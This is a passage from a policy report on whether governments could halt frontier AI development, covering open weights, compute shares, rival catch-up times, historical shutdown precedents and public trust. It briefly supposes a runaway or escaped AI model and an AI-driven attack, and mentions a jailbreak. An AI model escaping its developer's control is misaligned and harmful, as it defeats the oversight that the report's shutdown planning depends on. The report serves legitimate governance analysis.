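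A government could still limit the use of published weights. The most capable open-weight models are too big for an ordinary home computer, so most people use them through data centres. Officials could order domestic cloud companies to stop hosting a particular model and ask download sites to remove it. That would deter casual users but not a foreign government or a well-equipped criminal group.

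Controls on AI models work better before publication than after. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to limiting open releases, but they expect that preventing use afterwards would be very difficult. They would prefer not to monitor home computers but concede that this may be necessary once advanced models have spread. Each open release of a powerful model could therefore make a later halt more intrusive for people who have nothing to do with AI.

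This is a reason to test models before publication, but it does not settle whether governments should ban open weights. Defenders use these models too, as Hugging Face did in July when closed models refused its requests. A ban in one country would also leave its companies relying on open models published in other countries.

### Internal models and compute abroad

An order to halt frontier development would have to cover internal use explicitly, because the most capable model in the world may not be on sale. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months. During that time, only the company knows exactly what the model can do and who is using it, so officials would need a way to learn that it exists. Barnett and colleagues give high grades to compulsory reports on capabilities and to protected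 channels for whistleblowers, and a medium grade to auditors stationed inside the company. All of these have to be in place before the incident.

Compute abroad is hard even to count. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese users can draw on the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s, Nvidia chips that analysts use as a unit of compute, including chips rented in other countries. A separate calculation, based on how much compute Chinese models need, gave nearly the same number, but ChinaTalk is confident in its estimate only to within a factor of ten. Smuggling is one reason for the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

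An American order would apply to data centres that American companies own abroad, although the host governments might object. It would not cover chips owned by foreign companies.

### How much compute would an order reach?

By a rough calculation from Epoch AI's customs-based figures, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips China makes itself.

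| Order | Share of compute it reaches | Share left running |
|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 72% | 28% |
| United States and China together | 82% | 18% |

The calculation assumes that chips delivered since 2022 are representative of those running today, that every data centre on a country's soil complies with the order, and that none abroad does. The last assumption is too pessimistic for the United States, because American companies own so much computing capacity overseas. The American share is also rising, and reached 78 per cent of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same data. China's share is less certain. An older count by Epoch AI, based on where large computing clusters were located in May 2025, put it at 15 per cent, which would raise the two countries' combined share to nearly 90 per cent.

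Even the 18 per cent of world capacity outside the United States and China is large in absolute terms. Stanford HAI's annual AI Index (2026) put world capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so that share would come to about 3 million, roughly as much as Chinese developers use in total. But those chips are scattered among many countries and owners, who mostly use them for other things. Somebody would have to gather a good part of them, along with a skilled team, to replace a halted frontier laboratory.

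The share of compute also understates how much an American order can affect the frontier. Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States. If American developers obeyed, the world's most advanced work would stop, and the 28 per cent of compute still running would belong mainly to developers some distance behind.

### How long before others catch up?

That distance limits how long a unilateral halt could keep the frontier from advancing. If American developers stopped completely and everyone else continued at the Americans' former pace, a rival seven months behind would reach the frozen frontier in seven months, or in fourteen at half that pace.

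| Who is catching up | Months to reach the frozen frontier |
|---|---|
| Open-weight developers, on general ability (Epoch AI) | 4 |
| Open-weight developers, on hacking (Barry) | 6 to 7 |
| Chinese developers, average since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 7, with a range of 4 to 14 |
| Chinese developers, allowing for unreleased American models (ChinaTalk) | About 9 |
| Chinese developers with no American work to follow (ChinaTalk) | 13 to 14 |

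Seven months is a sensible central estimate. The last row matters because Chinese developers learn a good deal from American ones, partly by training on their models' output (distillation). A halt that took American models off the market would remove much of that help. By ChinaTalk's figures, Chinese developers relying on their own compute would need 13 to 14 months to reach today's American level. But they would keep what they had already learned, so the true figure is probably between 7 and 14 months.

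Other measurements do not narrow down the size of the gap much. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, whose work the Hindustan Times article reports, found Chinese models four to six months behind on published tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. He suspects that developers are training their models to do well on the published tests. Researchers also disagree about the trend. In July the UK's AI Security Institute found that the gap for open-weight models had shrunk to between four and seven months, from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. By November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* was predicting that the gap would widen to as much as nine months, because the United States had tightened the rules on renting chips and American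 companies were making distillation harder.

A 30-day halt would cut American developers' seven-month lead over China only to about six months, while a six-month halt might cut it to one. ChinaTalk argues that the United States could restrict its developers without losing first place, but that argument is about limits on compute and automated research, under which American work would continue. A complete stop would put the lead at greater risk.

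### A brief halt against a slow leak

The case that a halt is feasible rests on how few organisations it would involve. Frontier developers are few and American, five companies own most of the chips, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading chip, according to Stanford HAI. These facts suggest that a halt lasting days or weeks is feasible. TSMC matters less over that period than people sometimes suggest, because a ban on new chips would not affect those already installed. It would matter more in a long halt. At the current rate of growth, seven months without new chips would leave the world with half the compute it would otherwise have had.

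A halt would be incomplete from the start, as the opposing argument holds, because open-weight models remain available, foreign developers keep working, and the largest developers use less than half of the world's compute. In the first weeks, though, the capabilities that spread despite the halt would mostly be ones that already existed some months earlier. A rival catching up hardly matters if officials want to stop a particular runaway model or investigate a failed test. But if they want to keep a new capability out of everyone's hands, the halt will fail within about a year, and perhaps within four months.

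An American order could therefore probably halt most frontier development for a few weeks if the companies obeyed and officials had prepared. It could not do so indefinitely. Even Barnett and colleagues, who want governments to be able to halt AI worldwide, treat an emergency shutdown as a first step. In their "Last-minute Wake-up" plan, governments first deal with the emergency and then set up worldwide monitoring of compute, which depends on other countries joining. A government that halted development without such a plan would have a few months to produce one.

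## How have governments taken control of industries after past shocks?

In March 1933 the Roosevelt administration closed every bank in the United States, then had about a week to work out how to reopen them. American and Japanese governments have since halted, restricted or taken over other complex industries after a sudden danger. One intervention lasted for years, and another cleared the airspace within a few hours. These cases are the best available evidence on how a halt to frontier AI development might go, though none is a close match.

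### The bank closure of 1933

The national panic grew out of a closure in Michigan, where the governor shut the state's banks on 14 February to save one failing bank in Detroit. *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* (Silber, 2009) argues that this frightened depositors elsewhere, who concluded that their own banks were unsafe. The public withdrew about $1.78 billion in cash in the four weeks to 8 March, and by the time Roosevelt acted, every state had banks that were closed or limiting withdrawals. A shutdown order against one AI developer could set off a similar rush, because rivals who expected to be next would have a reason to move their model weights abroad before they were shut down too.

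Roosevelt proclaimed a four-day bank closure on 5 March, the day after he took office. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Emergency Powers* (1996) explains that he relied on a clause in the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, which let the president regulate dealings in gold and currency but seemed to apply only in wartime. Congress met on 9 March, extended the clause to any national emergency the president declared, and approved everything Roosevelt had done under it since 4 March. According to Greene's *Emergency Banking Act of 1933*, the bill passed that evening, and many members had no chance to read it. Congress could move so fast partly because Treasury staff had prepared the bill under the outgoing president, Herbert Hoover.

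Roosevelt's bank closure therefore rested on weak legal authority for only a few days before Congress, which his party dominated, approved it. Congress did not approve Truman's steel seizure in 1952, and the Supreme Court ended it. A president who closed AI laboratories without clear authority would risk the same outcome unless Congress acted as quickly as it did for Roosevelt. The clause Roosevelt used has applied only in wartime since 1977, when Congress restricted it and passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) for other emergencies. IEEPA covers only threats that come largely from abroad.

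Reopening the banks was harder than closing them. Roosevelt missed his own deadline and extended the closure on 9 March. Three days later he said on the radio that only banks the Treasury judged sound would reopen. They reopened on 13 March in the 12 cities with a Federal Reserve Bank, the next day in about 250 other cities, and then in the rest of the country. Depositors queued to put their money back, and by the end of the month they had returned two-thirds of the cash they had withdrawn. But 4,215 banks, with deposits of nearly $4 billion, were still closed on 12 April.

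Historians disagree about why this worked. Silber credits an unofficial guarantee. The new law let the Federal Reserve, the central bank, print currency against a bank's assets, and Roosevelt promised to ask Congress to cover any losses, so a reopened bank could not run out of cash. In *The Logic and Legitimacy of Bank Supervision*, Conti-Brown and Vanatta (2021) give more credit to the government's bank supervisors, who had identified weak banks for years but could not close them. The economist Barrie Wigmore, whom Silber quotes, doubted the quality of the review because officials had no standards for deciding which banks should reopen. He and Peter Temin attributed the later rise in share prices to Roosevelt's devaluation of the dollar.

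Silber replies that the stock market rose 15 per cent on 15 March, the day it reopened. That rise only just passes his test of statistical significance, and share prices move for many reasons. The returning cash is better evidence for his view, because expecting a devaluation gives people a reason to buy shares but not to return banknotes to a bank.

The disagreement matters for AI. If the supervisors were essential, a government needs staff who know the leading models before a crisis begins. If the guarantee mattered more, the precedent is much less useful, because a credible promise of money can stop a bank run, which is driven by fear, but no promise can make a dangerous model safe.

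The legal emergency lasted decades longer than the panic. Truman's *Amending Proclamations March 6 and March 9 1933 and Executive Order* (1947) adjusted Roosevelt's orders 14 years later, and the Treasury did not formally cancel them until 1982.

### The atomic monopoly of 1946

Congress took much longer over atomic energy. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and Truman signed a law on controlling the technology a year later. Drafting took most of that time, and included a failed Army-backed bill, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The delay did little harm because the Army already ran the whole American programme. Congress only had to decide who would run an industry the state had built, rather than take one from private owners.

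The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave control of atomic energy to a five-member civilian commission, which became the sole owner of every plant that could make enough fissionable material for a bomb within a reasonable time. Smaller research plants were exempt, much as AI bills exempt models that cost little to develop. The commission also took ownership of all fissionable material in the country, and private owners received compensation. Transferring more than trivial amounts of mined uranium required a licence. The commission could inspect research, and had to do so frequently wherever researchers produced fissionable material. Anyone who disclosed atomic secrets with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty if a jury recommended it.

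The Act also shut out Britain, whose scientists had helped to build the bomb. Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had agreed in 1944 that "full collaboration" would continue after the war. In November 1945 Truman signed a memorandum with the British and Canadian prime ministers that called for "full and effective cooperation". *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum by Arneson, describes how this cooperation broke down. Britain announced that it would build reactors to make plutonium, and American officials hesitated to help put such plants in a country so exposed to attack. Truman told Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, that he had promised to share basic science but not information about building plants.

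These talks had already broken down when the Act passed, but the Act made the quarrel harder to settle. According to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, the original bill offered some exchange of scientific information with other countries. The final version barred any exchange on industrial uses until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. In January 1948 the two governments agreed to share information in limited areas, but Arneson reports that the Act kept the Americans from sharing as much as Britain wanted.

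*What's the Context?* (2022), from the UK government's history blog, describes how a small group of ministers secretly decided in January 1947 that Britain would build its own atomic bomb, without the colleagues responsible for spending and knowing that the country could not afford it. Attlee's ministers had leaned towards a bomb since 1945, so they might have built one even if the United States had helped. Soviet spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had passed atomic secrets to Moscow. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and Britain followed in 1952.

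The American government therefore kept control of its own industry, but just over three years after the Act, another government also had the bomb. The United States relaxed the Act's restrictions in stages. Congress let private companies own reactors under licence in 1954, and the country resumed close nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1958.

The Act controlled uranium better than knowledge, and model weights share some properties with both. Like uranium, they are scarce, and a rival that couldn't steal them would need years and a great deal of money to produce its own. But a spy can copy them like a document, and the owner may not notice.

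### Clearing the sky in 2001

On September 11, 2001, the US government shut down civil aviation in less than a morning. According to a timeline later published by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the air traffic control centre in Boston stopped departures in its own region at 9:04 a.m., a minute after a second hijacked airliner hit the World Trade Center. At 9:06 the FAA banned takeoffs bound for New York's airspace from neighbouring regions, and at 9:08 it extended this ban to the whole country. It banned all civilian takeoffs at 9:25. At 9:45, after a third aircraft had hit the Pentagon, it ordered every aircraft in the air to land at the nearest airport.

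More than 4,500 aircraft were flying at the time. *Shutting Down the Sky* (Dwyre, 2021), an account from the US National Archives, says the sky was clear of commercial and private flights by 12:16 p.m. *Shutdown of National Airspace System Was 'Organized Mayhem'* (AIN, 2001), a report in the aviation trade press, puts the last landing in the continental United States at 2:07 p.m. By either account, clearing the airspace took less than four and a half hours.

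The FAA already had legal authority over American airspace, so it could clear the skies in 2001 without a new law or a declared emergency. It also had a Cold War plan for doing so, and officials used the plan's main procedures without formally invoking it. The military had practised by grounding civil aircraft in 1960, 1961 and 1962, but AIN found no publicly acknowledged field test after that. Few if any of the controllers on duty in 2001 could have taken part in such an exercise, but they landed aircraft every day, and the order required them to land many at once.

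AI companies routinely do something equivalent when they withdraw a faulty model and go back to an older one. A shutdown order that uses the same steps would probably go better than one that depends on an untested procedure.

How the FAA organised people mattered more than how many were involved. One command centre directed all of its roughly 17,500 controllers, who were already in radio contact with most of the pilots. The Boston centre could also act without waiting for headquarters. A cloud company could similarly authorise its duty engineers to suspend a suspect training run.

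Controllers could see on radar who was still flying, and fighter jets intercepted some of those who disobeyed. On 12 September, two F-16s escorted a small Cessna to the ground in West Virginia. But compliance was incomplete. Officials admitted they could hardly prevent takeoffs from the country's more than 15,000 airfields without control towers. When limited flying resumed, some private operators gave false call signs to get around the rules.

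The FAA reopened US airspace at 11 a.m. on 13 September, two days after the September 11 attacks, but only for airports that had passed an 11-point security check. Fewer than 100 had passed that morning, and at least 200 had by mid-afternoon. Other kinds of flying resumed over the next five days in an order that struck some pilots as arbitrary. Crop dusters went back to work on 14 September, stopped again two days later after warnings of a chemical attack, and resumed on the 18th. While nothing was flying, the FAA's website showed a green code for short delays at every major airport.

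A week after the attacks, only 60 per cent of commercial flights had returned. Continental and US Airways had together announced 23,000 job cuts, and members of the House of Representatives had already proposed a $15 billion bailout. Much of this damage came from passengers' fear and new security checks, so nobody can say how much the grounding itself cost.

A milder measure was available in 2001. The FAA had rationed flights in August 1981, when most of its controllers went on strike. It made airlines cancel about half of their peak-hour flights at 22 major airports and gave priority to medical and military flights. That worked because the danger was too much traffic for too few controllers. In 2001 a single aircraft could be a weapon, so halving the traffic would have achieved little. Officials considering whether to throttle an AI model or shut it down face the same choice. Throttling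 helps if the harm grows with use, but not if one user or one copy can cause a disaster.

### A request to close Hamaoka

On 6 May 2011, Japan's prime minister, Naoto Kan, publicly asked Chubu Electric to stop the reactors at its Hamaoka nuclear plant until it had built better defences against a tsunami. He had no power to order the plant to close. An earthquake and tsunami had wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant, which belonged to a different company, on 11 March. Hamaoka, on the coast south-west of Tokyo, had not had an accident, but government seismologists put the chance of a magnitude 8 earthquake in the area within 30 years at 87 per cent.

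Chubu's directors agreed three days later, and the company had shut down both operating reactors by 14 May. The shutdown was easy to verify because the plant had government inspectors and grid operators could see that it had stopped generating. The company expected to spend about ¥250 billion a year on extra fuel for its other power stations.

Chubu could have refused, but that would have meant defying the prime minister eight weeks after the worst nuclear accident in a generation. The company would also need the government's goodwill on safety approvals and electricity prices for years afterwards. OpenAI was in a similar position in June 2026, when it limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

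Hamaoka is the only case here in which a government stopped a particular company's plant because of an accident at another company's. Officials might want to do the same with AI if one developer's model escaped and a rival had a similar model in training. The precedent suggests that a public request can be enough when people are frightened and the company depends on the state. It also shows that an informal halt can last for years. Kan's request set a condition for restarting but no end date. Japan replaced its nuclear regulator and tightened its safety rules before Chubu could restart, and none of Hamaoka's reactors has run since.

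### The virus research pause of 2014

In October 2014, US officials withheld funding to slow experiments designed to make viruses more dangerous. That summer, government laboratories had mishandled anthrax and a dangerous bird flu virus, and staff had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room. None of these accidents came from such experiments, but they revived an argument about them that had begun in 2011.

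The White House announced that the government would not fund new work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more easily spread through the air among mammals. It asked scientists already doing such work to stop voluntarily, whoever funded it. The pause affected 21 projects at first, and officials later let 10 of them continue. It ended in December 2017, when the government adopted a system for reviewing such proposals individually.

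This control was slow and partial. The government took about four months to act, could not stop privately funded or foreign laboratories, and relied mostly on grant records to know who was doing what. This case is still the closest parallel to a halt on AI development, because it is the only one of the five aimed at research itself. But the method depends on public funding, and frontier AI companies pay for their training runs with private money. The government would have to threaten to cancel contracts instead, and a large developer could survive without them.

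### The five cases compared

| | Banks, 1933 | Atomic energy, 1946 | Aircraft, 2001 | Hamaoka, 2011 | Virus research, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Bank runs | First use of atomic bombs | Hijackings | Accident at another plant | Laboratory accidents |
| Legal basis | Stretched wartime law, ratified within days | New law | Standing authority over airspace | None, a public request | Control of federal grants |
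| Time to act | One day after the inauguration | About a year | 42 minutes from the second crash to the landing order | Eight weeks to the request, eight more days to shut down | About four months |
| Who had to comply | Thousands of banks | Government contractors and a few laboratories | Pilots of more than 4,500 aircraft | One company | 21 research projects |
| Verification | Licences and bank examiners | State ownership and inspections | Radar and fighter jets | Inspectors and the power grid | Grant records |
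| Cost | A week without banks, and thousands still shut in April | A rift with Britain | Airline losses, partly from the attacks themselves | About ¥250 billion a year in fuel | Delayed research |
| Ending | Staged reopening from 13 March | Gradual relaxation from 1954 | Staged reopening from 13 September | No restart yet | Case-by-case review from December 2017 |

The fastest action came from an agency that already had legal authority, a way to contact everyone and a routine procedure for stopping activity. The slowest case, in 1946, involved an industry that the state already ran, so speed did not depend on having few organisations to deal with. However, Congress had no urgent need to act in 1946, so that case does not show how fast a new law could pass in a crisis, and the 1933 Act passed in a day.

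### How closely does AI resemble these industries?

Frontier AI depends on large physical sites, as aviation and nuclear power do. A government can find the biggest data centres about as easily as it can find an airport. But nobody can tell from outside which programs a data centre is running, whereas anyone can see that a runway is empty or a bank is shut. Open-weight models on ordinary hardware resemble the small aircraft that took off from airfields without a tower in 2001. The FAA could tolerate a few of those flights because small aircraft are less dangerous than airliners. A government could likewise tolerate scattered open-weight models as long as they remained less dangerous than the frontier model it was trying to stop.

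The precedents only partly support the common claim that an AI crisis would be harder to manage because nobody would know the culprit. When the FAA grounded every flight, it did not know who the hijackers were or how many more there might be, but it knew that the weapon was an aircraft. That was enough to justify stopping all flights for two days. After an AI attack, officials might similarly suspend every large developer's most capable models while they looked for the source. But if they could not tell whether the attacker was an AI or a human hacker, as in the RAND exercises, they would not know what the weapon was.

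AI differs most from these precedents in the competition it faces. No American bank could win customers from another while all were closed. Foreign airlines could not take over routes inside the United States in 2001, and Chubu supplied its own region. Competition mattered more for atomic weapons, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after Hiroshima. Chinese AI developers are about seven months behind, so an American halt would leave much less time before a rival caught up.

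Stopping an activity also removed more of the danger in some of these industries than it would in AI. Nobody can fly a parked airliner into a building, but a model that its developer has taken offline is harmless only if no copy exists elsewhere. Copies are also hard to rule out. The commission that took over atomic energy in 1946 could account for its plutonium by weighing it, but no similar measurement of a data centre can establish that nobody has copied a model's weights.

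A halt is also easier to end when officials have a test for restarting. Bank examiners had records on the banks they were judging, and the FAA had a checklist for airports. Both tests were imperfect, but people accepted them well enough to use banks and aeroplanes again. No such test exists for frontier AI. When the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic in June 2026, it published no standard for other developers to meet. Without a standard, the conditions for restarting can grow stricter during a halt, as they did at Hamaoka after the plant's owner agreed to close it temporarily.

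The 2001 grounding is the best guide to a halt of a few days, provided officials know which systems to stop. The 1946 case is more relevant to anything much longer, because rivals and allies then pursued the technology by themselves. None of the five cases covers a halt of several months to a fast-moving private industry with a foreign competitor close behind.

### Shocks that led to little control

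These cases also give too favourable a picture. A government acted in all five, so they cannot show how often a shock leads to intervention. In the banking crisis, for example, Silber's figures show that an average of 1,699 American banks a year suspended business from 1930 to 1932, but the federal government did not impose a national closure in those years.

The 2017 theft of data from Equifax, one of three companies that keep credit records on most American adults, is a closer parallel to many possible AI incidents. That September, Equifax disclosed that hackers had taken personal information, including social security numbers, from what turned out to be about 147 million people. Congress held angry hearings and then required credit companies to let people freeze their records for free, but it passed no general law on data security. Equifax agreed in 2019 to pay up to $700 million in a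 settlement and stayed in business throughout.

The government had several of the advantages that helped in the other cases. The industry had only three large credit companies, all well known and within reach of American law. But the harm was spread thinly over millions of people, most of whom could not see it, and the government did not publicly charge anyone until 2020, when it accused four members of the Chinese military. Shutting down the companies would also have disrupted lending across the country without getting the data back.

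The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face killed nobody and led to no public federal order. It was more like the Equifax data theft than the September 11 attacks.

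## How much public trust and political agreement do emergency controls need?

Franklin Roosevelt closed America's banks by proclamation in 1933, but he could not order depositors to bring their cash back. They did so because they believed the reopened banks were safe. Similarly, an order to halt frontier AI development would need a few companies to obey it immediately, and then might need millions of people to put up with it for weeks.

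"Social cohesion", the usual name for what a country needs in a crisis, covers at least six things that officials can observe separately. A country may have some of them without the others, so the phrase is too vague to plan with.

### What cohesion consists of

| Part of cohesion | How to observe it | Needed on the first day? | Needed after several weeks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among political leaders | Votes in Congress, public criticism | No, if a statute already covers the order | Yes, especially if Congress has to extend the order |
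| Public trust in government | Surveys | No | Yes, if people lose services or cannot see the evidence |
| Trust in other people | Surveys | No | Somewhat, because people accept costs more readily when others bear them too |
| Shared facts | Whether officials, companies and outside experts agree on what happened | Among the officials deciding | Among the public as well |
| Cooperation from companies and engineers | Compliance, incident reports | Yes | Yes |
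| Agreement between levels of government | Conflicting orders, lawsuits by states | Rarely | Yes, if states help to enforce the order or run services that use the model |

Emergency controls depend first on company cooperation, because officials rely on developers both to learn of a danger and to remove it. The June 2026 order against Anthropic followed a warning from Amazon's chief executive, and Anthropic switched off the models itself. A government can eventually force a company to comply, through the courts or its cloud provider, but an engineer who thinks the order is absurd may not volunteer information about every copy of the weights.

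Officials can easily overlook the need for shared facts because they have usually seen more evidence than anyone else. In June, officials treated a jailbreak of Fable 5 as a threat to national security, while most outside experts considered it routine. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that governments prepare in advance to explain an AI crisis, so they can win support without causing panic or blaming the wrong party. This is sensible, but governments still need evidence to support their explanation.

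### The rally effect

Governments often gain support when a crisis begins. In *Presidential Popularity from Truman to Johnson* (1970), the political scientist John Mueller analysed about 300 Gallup polls taken between 1945 and 1969. He tried to predict a president's approval rating from time in office, economic slumps, wars and major international events. The short-lived rise in support that follows some of these events is now called the rally effect.

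*Anatomy of a Rally Effect* (Hetherington and Nelson, 2003) describes Mueller's criteria for events that rally the public around the president. The event must be international, involve the United States and particularly the president directly, and be "specific, dramatic, and sharply focused". His examples included sudden military interventions and technological surprises such as the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957. He found that the public reacted to good and bad events in about the same way.

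By that definition, a foreign attack using AI or a sudden Chinese breakthrough could set off a rally, but an accident inside an American laboratory probably would not. This gives officials a political reason to describe an AI danger as foreign, in addition to the legal reason they already have under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

Richard Brody, another political scientist, extended the record to later presidents in 1991 and asked why some qualifying events produced no rally. North Korea's seizure of the American ship *Pueblo* in 1968 did not raise Lyndon Johnson's approval, but Cambodian forces' seizure of the *Mayaguez* in 1975 did raise Gerald Ford's. Brody argued that rallies happen when opposition leaders, mostly in Congress, hold back from criticising the president or offer cautious support. Journalists then have little criticism to report, and the public concludes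 that the president must be doing well.

Hetherington and Nelson object that Brody may have cause and effect reversed, because opposition leaders often keep quiet after noticing that the public has rallied. When Iranian militants seized the American embassy in 1979, the Republican candidate John Connally criticised Jimmy Carter the next day. The public reacted so badly that Connally reversed himself and called on Americans to rally behind the president. Democratic leaders also retreated after attacking Ronald Reagan's invasion of Grenada. A simpler explanation for the difference between 1968 and 1975 is that Johnson left the *Pueblo* in captivity, while Ford sent in the marines.

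One view is that patriotism starts a rally in public support, and the behaviour of opposition leaders strongly influences how long it lasts. Results also matter. President Carter's approval jumped after the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran, then fell steeply when he could not free the hostages. For an emergency AI order, how long a rally lasts matters more than how it starts, because a company facing criminal penalties will probably obey on the first day regardless of the polls.

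### Approval ratings since 2001

The largest rally in public support on record followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. George W. Bush's approval rose from 51 per cent on 10 September to 90 per cent on 22 September. Among Democrats it rose from 28 per cent in August to 84 per cent. Democratic leaders kept supporting his conduct of the war on terrorism through 2002 while attacking him over the economy. His approval was still 68 per cent in November 2002.

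Trust in government rose almost as sharply but fell much sooner. In March 2001, 30 per cent of Americans said they trusted the federal government to do what was right always or most of the time. Two weeks after the attacks the figure was 64 per cent. By December it had dropped to 49 per cent, and by the following July it was close to its March 2001 level.

An ABC News poll from January 2002 helps to explain the fall. In it, 69 per cent of people trusted the government when the question mentioned national security and terrorism, but only 38 per cent did when it mentioned matters like the economy and health care. People had come to trust the government with the emergency, but their view of its other work had barely changed. An AI shutdown could lose support in the same way once people see it as a policy that has broken their company's software rather than as a response to an attack.

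Large rallies were uncommon even before the recent growth in polarisation. *I graphed every president's approval rating during "rally around the flag" events* (Morris, 2026) uses net approval, the share who approve minus the share who disapprove. From the Second World War onwards, only three conflicts clearly raised it by ten points or more: the Gulf War (29), the Second World War (19) and the Iraq War (17). Changes in net approval also look larger than changes in ordinary approval, because someone who switches from disapproving to approving counts twice. Brody found that more than three-quarters of 45 crises, diplomatic moves and technological surprises produced rallies, but many of those must have been small.

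The most recent American cases produced no visible rally in presidential approval. Ramsay and Gallagher (2026), in *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag*, reviewed polls on the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. President Trump's average approval was 41 per cent just before the war and 39 per cent on 7 April. After he bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, his approval, which had long been falling, held at about 44 per cent for a few months but did not recover. By contrast, George H. W. Bush's approval rose from 64 to 89 per cent during the 1991 Gulf War, according to RealClearPolling's *How Trump's Approval Stacks Up Against Modern Wartime Presidents* (2026).

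Polarisation may explain why the strikes on Iran did not rally the public behind Trump. Mueller expected sudden military interventions to cause rallies, but RealClearPolling's *Has Operation Epic Fury Affected Trump’s Approval Rating?* describes large majorities of Republicans approving of the strikes and large majorities of Democrats disapproving. In Georgetown University's *Does U.S. Public Opinion Support President Trump on the War in Iran*, Professor Erin Hurley argues that a rally needs prominent politicians in both parties to send similar signals. This argument is close to Brody's theory and fits the war in Iran, which some members of Congress tried to restrict by resolution within days.

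But other explanations are possible. Hurley points out that the administration skipped the months of coalition-building and public argument that preceded the Gulf War. In polls from early March, 59 per cent of voters did not think Iran had posed an imminent military threat, and 59 per cent thought the president should have asked Congress first. Tariffs and immigration enforcement were also unpopular at the time, so Ramsay and Gallagher caution that nobody can neatly isolate the war's effect on the president's rating. The United States also started the war in 2026, whereas in 2001 it had been attacked.

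The approval data show that a president cannot count on a rally after a surprise decision with a disputed justification, such as the June order against Anthropic. They can't show whether polarisation has ended the rally effect altogether, because there has been no attack on the scale of 2001 to test it.

### Did lockdowns raise political support?

COVID-19 is a better guide than a war to how people react when their own government shuts things down. In *The effect of COVID‐19 lockdowns on political support*, Bol, Giani and colleagues (2020) could compare people who answered an online survey just before a national lockdown with people who answered just after. The survey, of about 1,000 adults in each of 15 Western European countries, happened to be under way in March 2020 when seven of the countries imposed lockdowns.

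Lockdowns raised the share of people intending to vote for the leader's party by about 4 percentage points. Trust in government and satisfaction with democracy each rose by about 3 per cent of the full scale. Closing schools or workplaces had no such effect. The survey firm sent invitations in batches, so whether someone answered before or after the lockdown was largely a matter of chance, and the two groups had similar ages, education and political views. This is stronger evidence that lockdowns caused the changes than a comparison between countries would be.

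But infections were rising daily, so people who answered later had also seen more frightening news. Bol and colleagues adjusted for deaths and the passage of time, and concluded that voters were rewarding governments for a necessary decision. The working paper *Political trust during the Covid-19 pandemic* disputes this with a Dutch household survey from the same month. It finds that the apparent effect of the lockdown came from trends already under way, and attributes the rise in trust to anxiety over exponentially rising cases.

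This dispute matters for AI. If voters reward decisive action, a government could gain support by shutting down a dangerous model before it hurts anyone. But if they rally out of fear, a precautionary shutdown would get little support, because the public would see the disruption but no disaster. The European data cannot settle the question, since every government in the study acted when people were already dying.

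Support can last longer than the American figures suggest. In *From rally to reality*, Zoch and Wamsler (2024) asked the same 6,501 people in Germany before and during the pandemic how much they trusted nine institutions, from the federal parliament to social media. On a four-point scale, average trust rose by 0.14 in the first year, about a third of a standard deviation, then fell in the second year to 0.09 below its pre-pandemic level. Trust in the federal government and parliament also fell back but stayed above its pre-pandemic level.

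Zoch and Wamsler link the later decline in trust to stricter rules, but the evidence is thin, because none of their measures of restrictions was statistically significantly related to trust in the second year. People may have just tired of the pandemic. Still, a rally that lasted a year would outlast most plausible halts to AI development, since a foreign rival could catch up with American developers in about seven to fourteen months if they stopped advancing. Germans trusted their political institutions more than people in many other democracies, so Americans might well lose patience sooner.

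### Partisan differences in compliance

Americans split along party lines within days of the first Covid-19 restrictions. *Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes in the early stages* reports a survey from 20–23 March 2020 that found consistent differences between the parties in hand-washing, social distancing and preferred policies.

Allcott, Boxell and colleagues (2020), in *Polarization and public health*, surveyed people and also used location data from about 45 million mobile devices to count visits to shops, restaurants and other public places. In the week of 6 April, people in strongly Republican counties made 11.5 per cent more visits than people in strongly Democratic ones, after adjusting for local infections, population density, income and state policy. In the week of 11 May, the difference was 15.2 per cent.

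Those gaps were small compared with how much both Democrats and Republicans changed their behaviour. Visits across the country had fallen by 64 per cent by early April, and the partisan gap that week was only 6.5 per cent of the fall. In a separate survey of 2,000 people, strong Democrats said they had cut contact with others by 72.1 per cent and strong Republicans by 67.8 per cent.

The parties disagreed more about the facts. Asked to predict new cases in April, strong Democrats expected an average of about 231,000 and strong Republicans about 174,000. To check whether people were just giving answers that favored their party, the researchers offered half of the respondents a chance to win up to $100 for an accurate prediction. The gap did not shrink, so the two groups seem to have actually believed different things.

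Fan, Orhun and Turjeman (2023), in *A tale of two pandemics*, tracked behaviour and beliefs for ten months and found that the partisan gap persisted, even among people at high risk of dying.

These findings don't prove that party loyalty caused the difference in behaviour. Allcott and colleagues found that the gap narrowed when they accounted for where people got their news, which suggests that conflicting messages from politicians and the media played a part, but they could not establish the cause. The gap was almost as large when they compared counties within the same state, where people lived under the same governor's rules, so getting governors to agree on a policy would not have been enough to get their voters to agree on the danger.

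### Trust and infection rates

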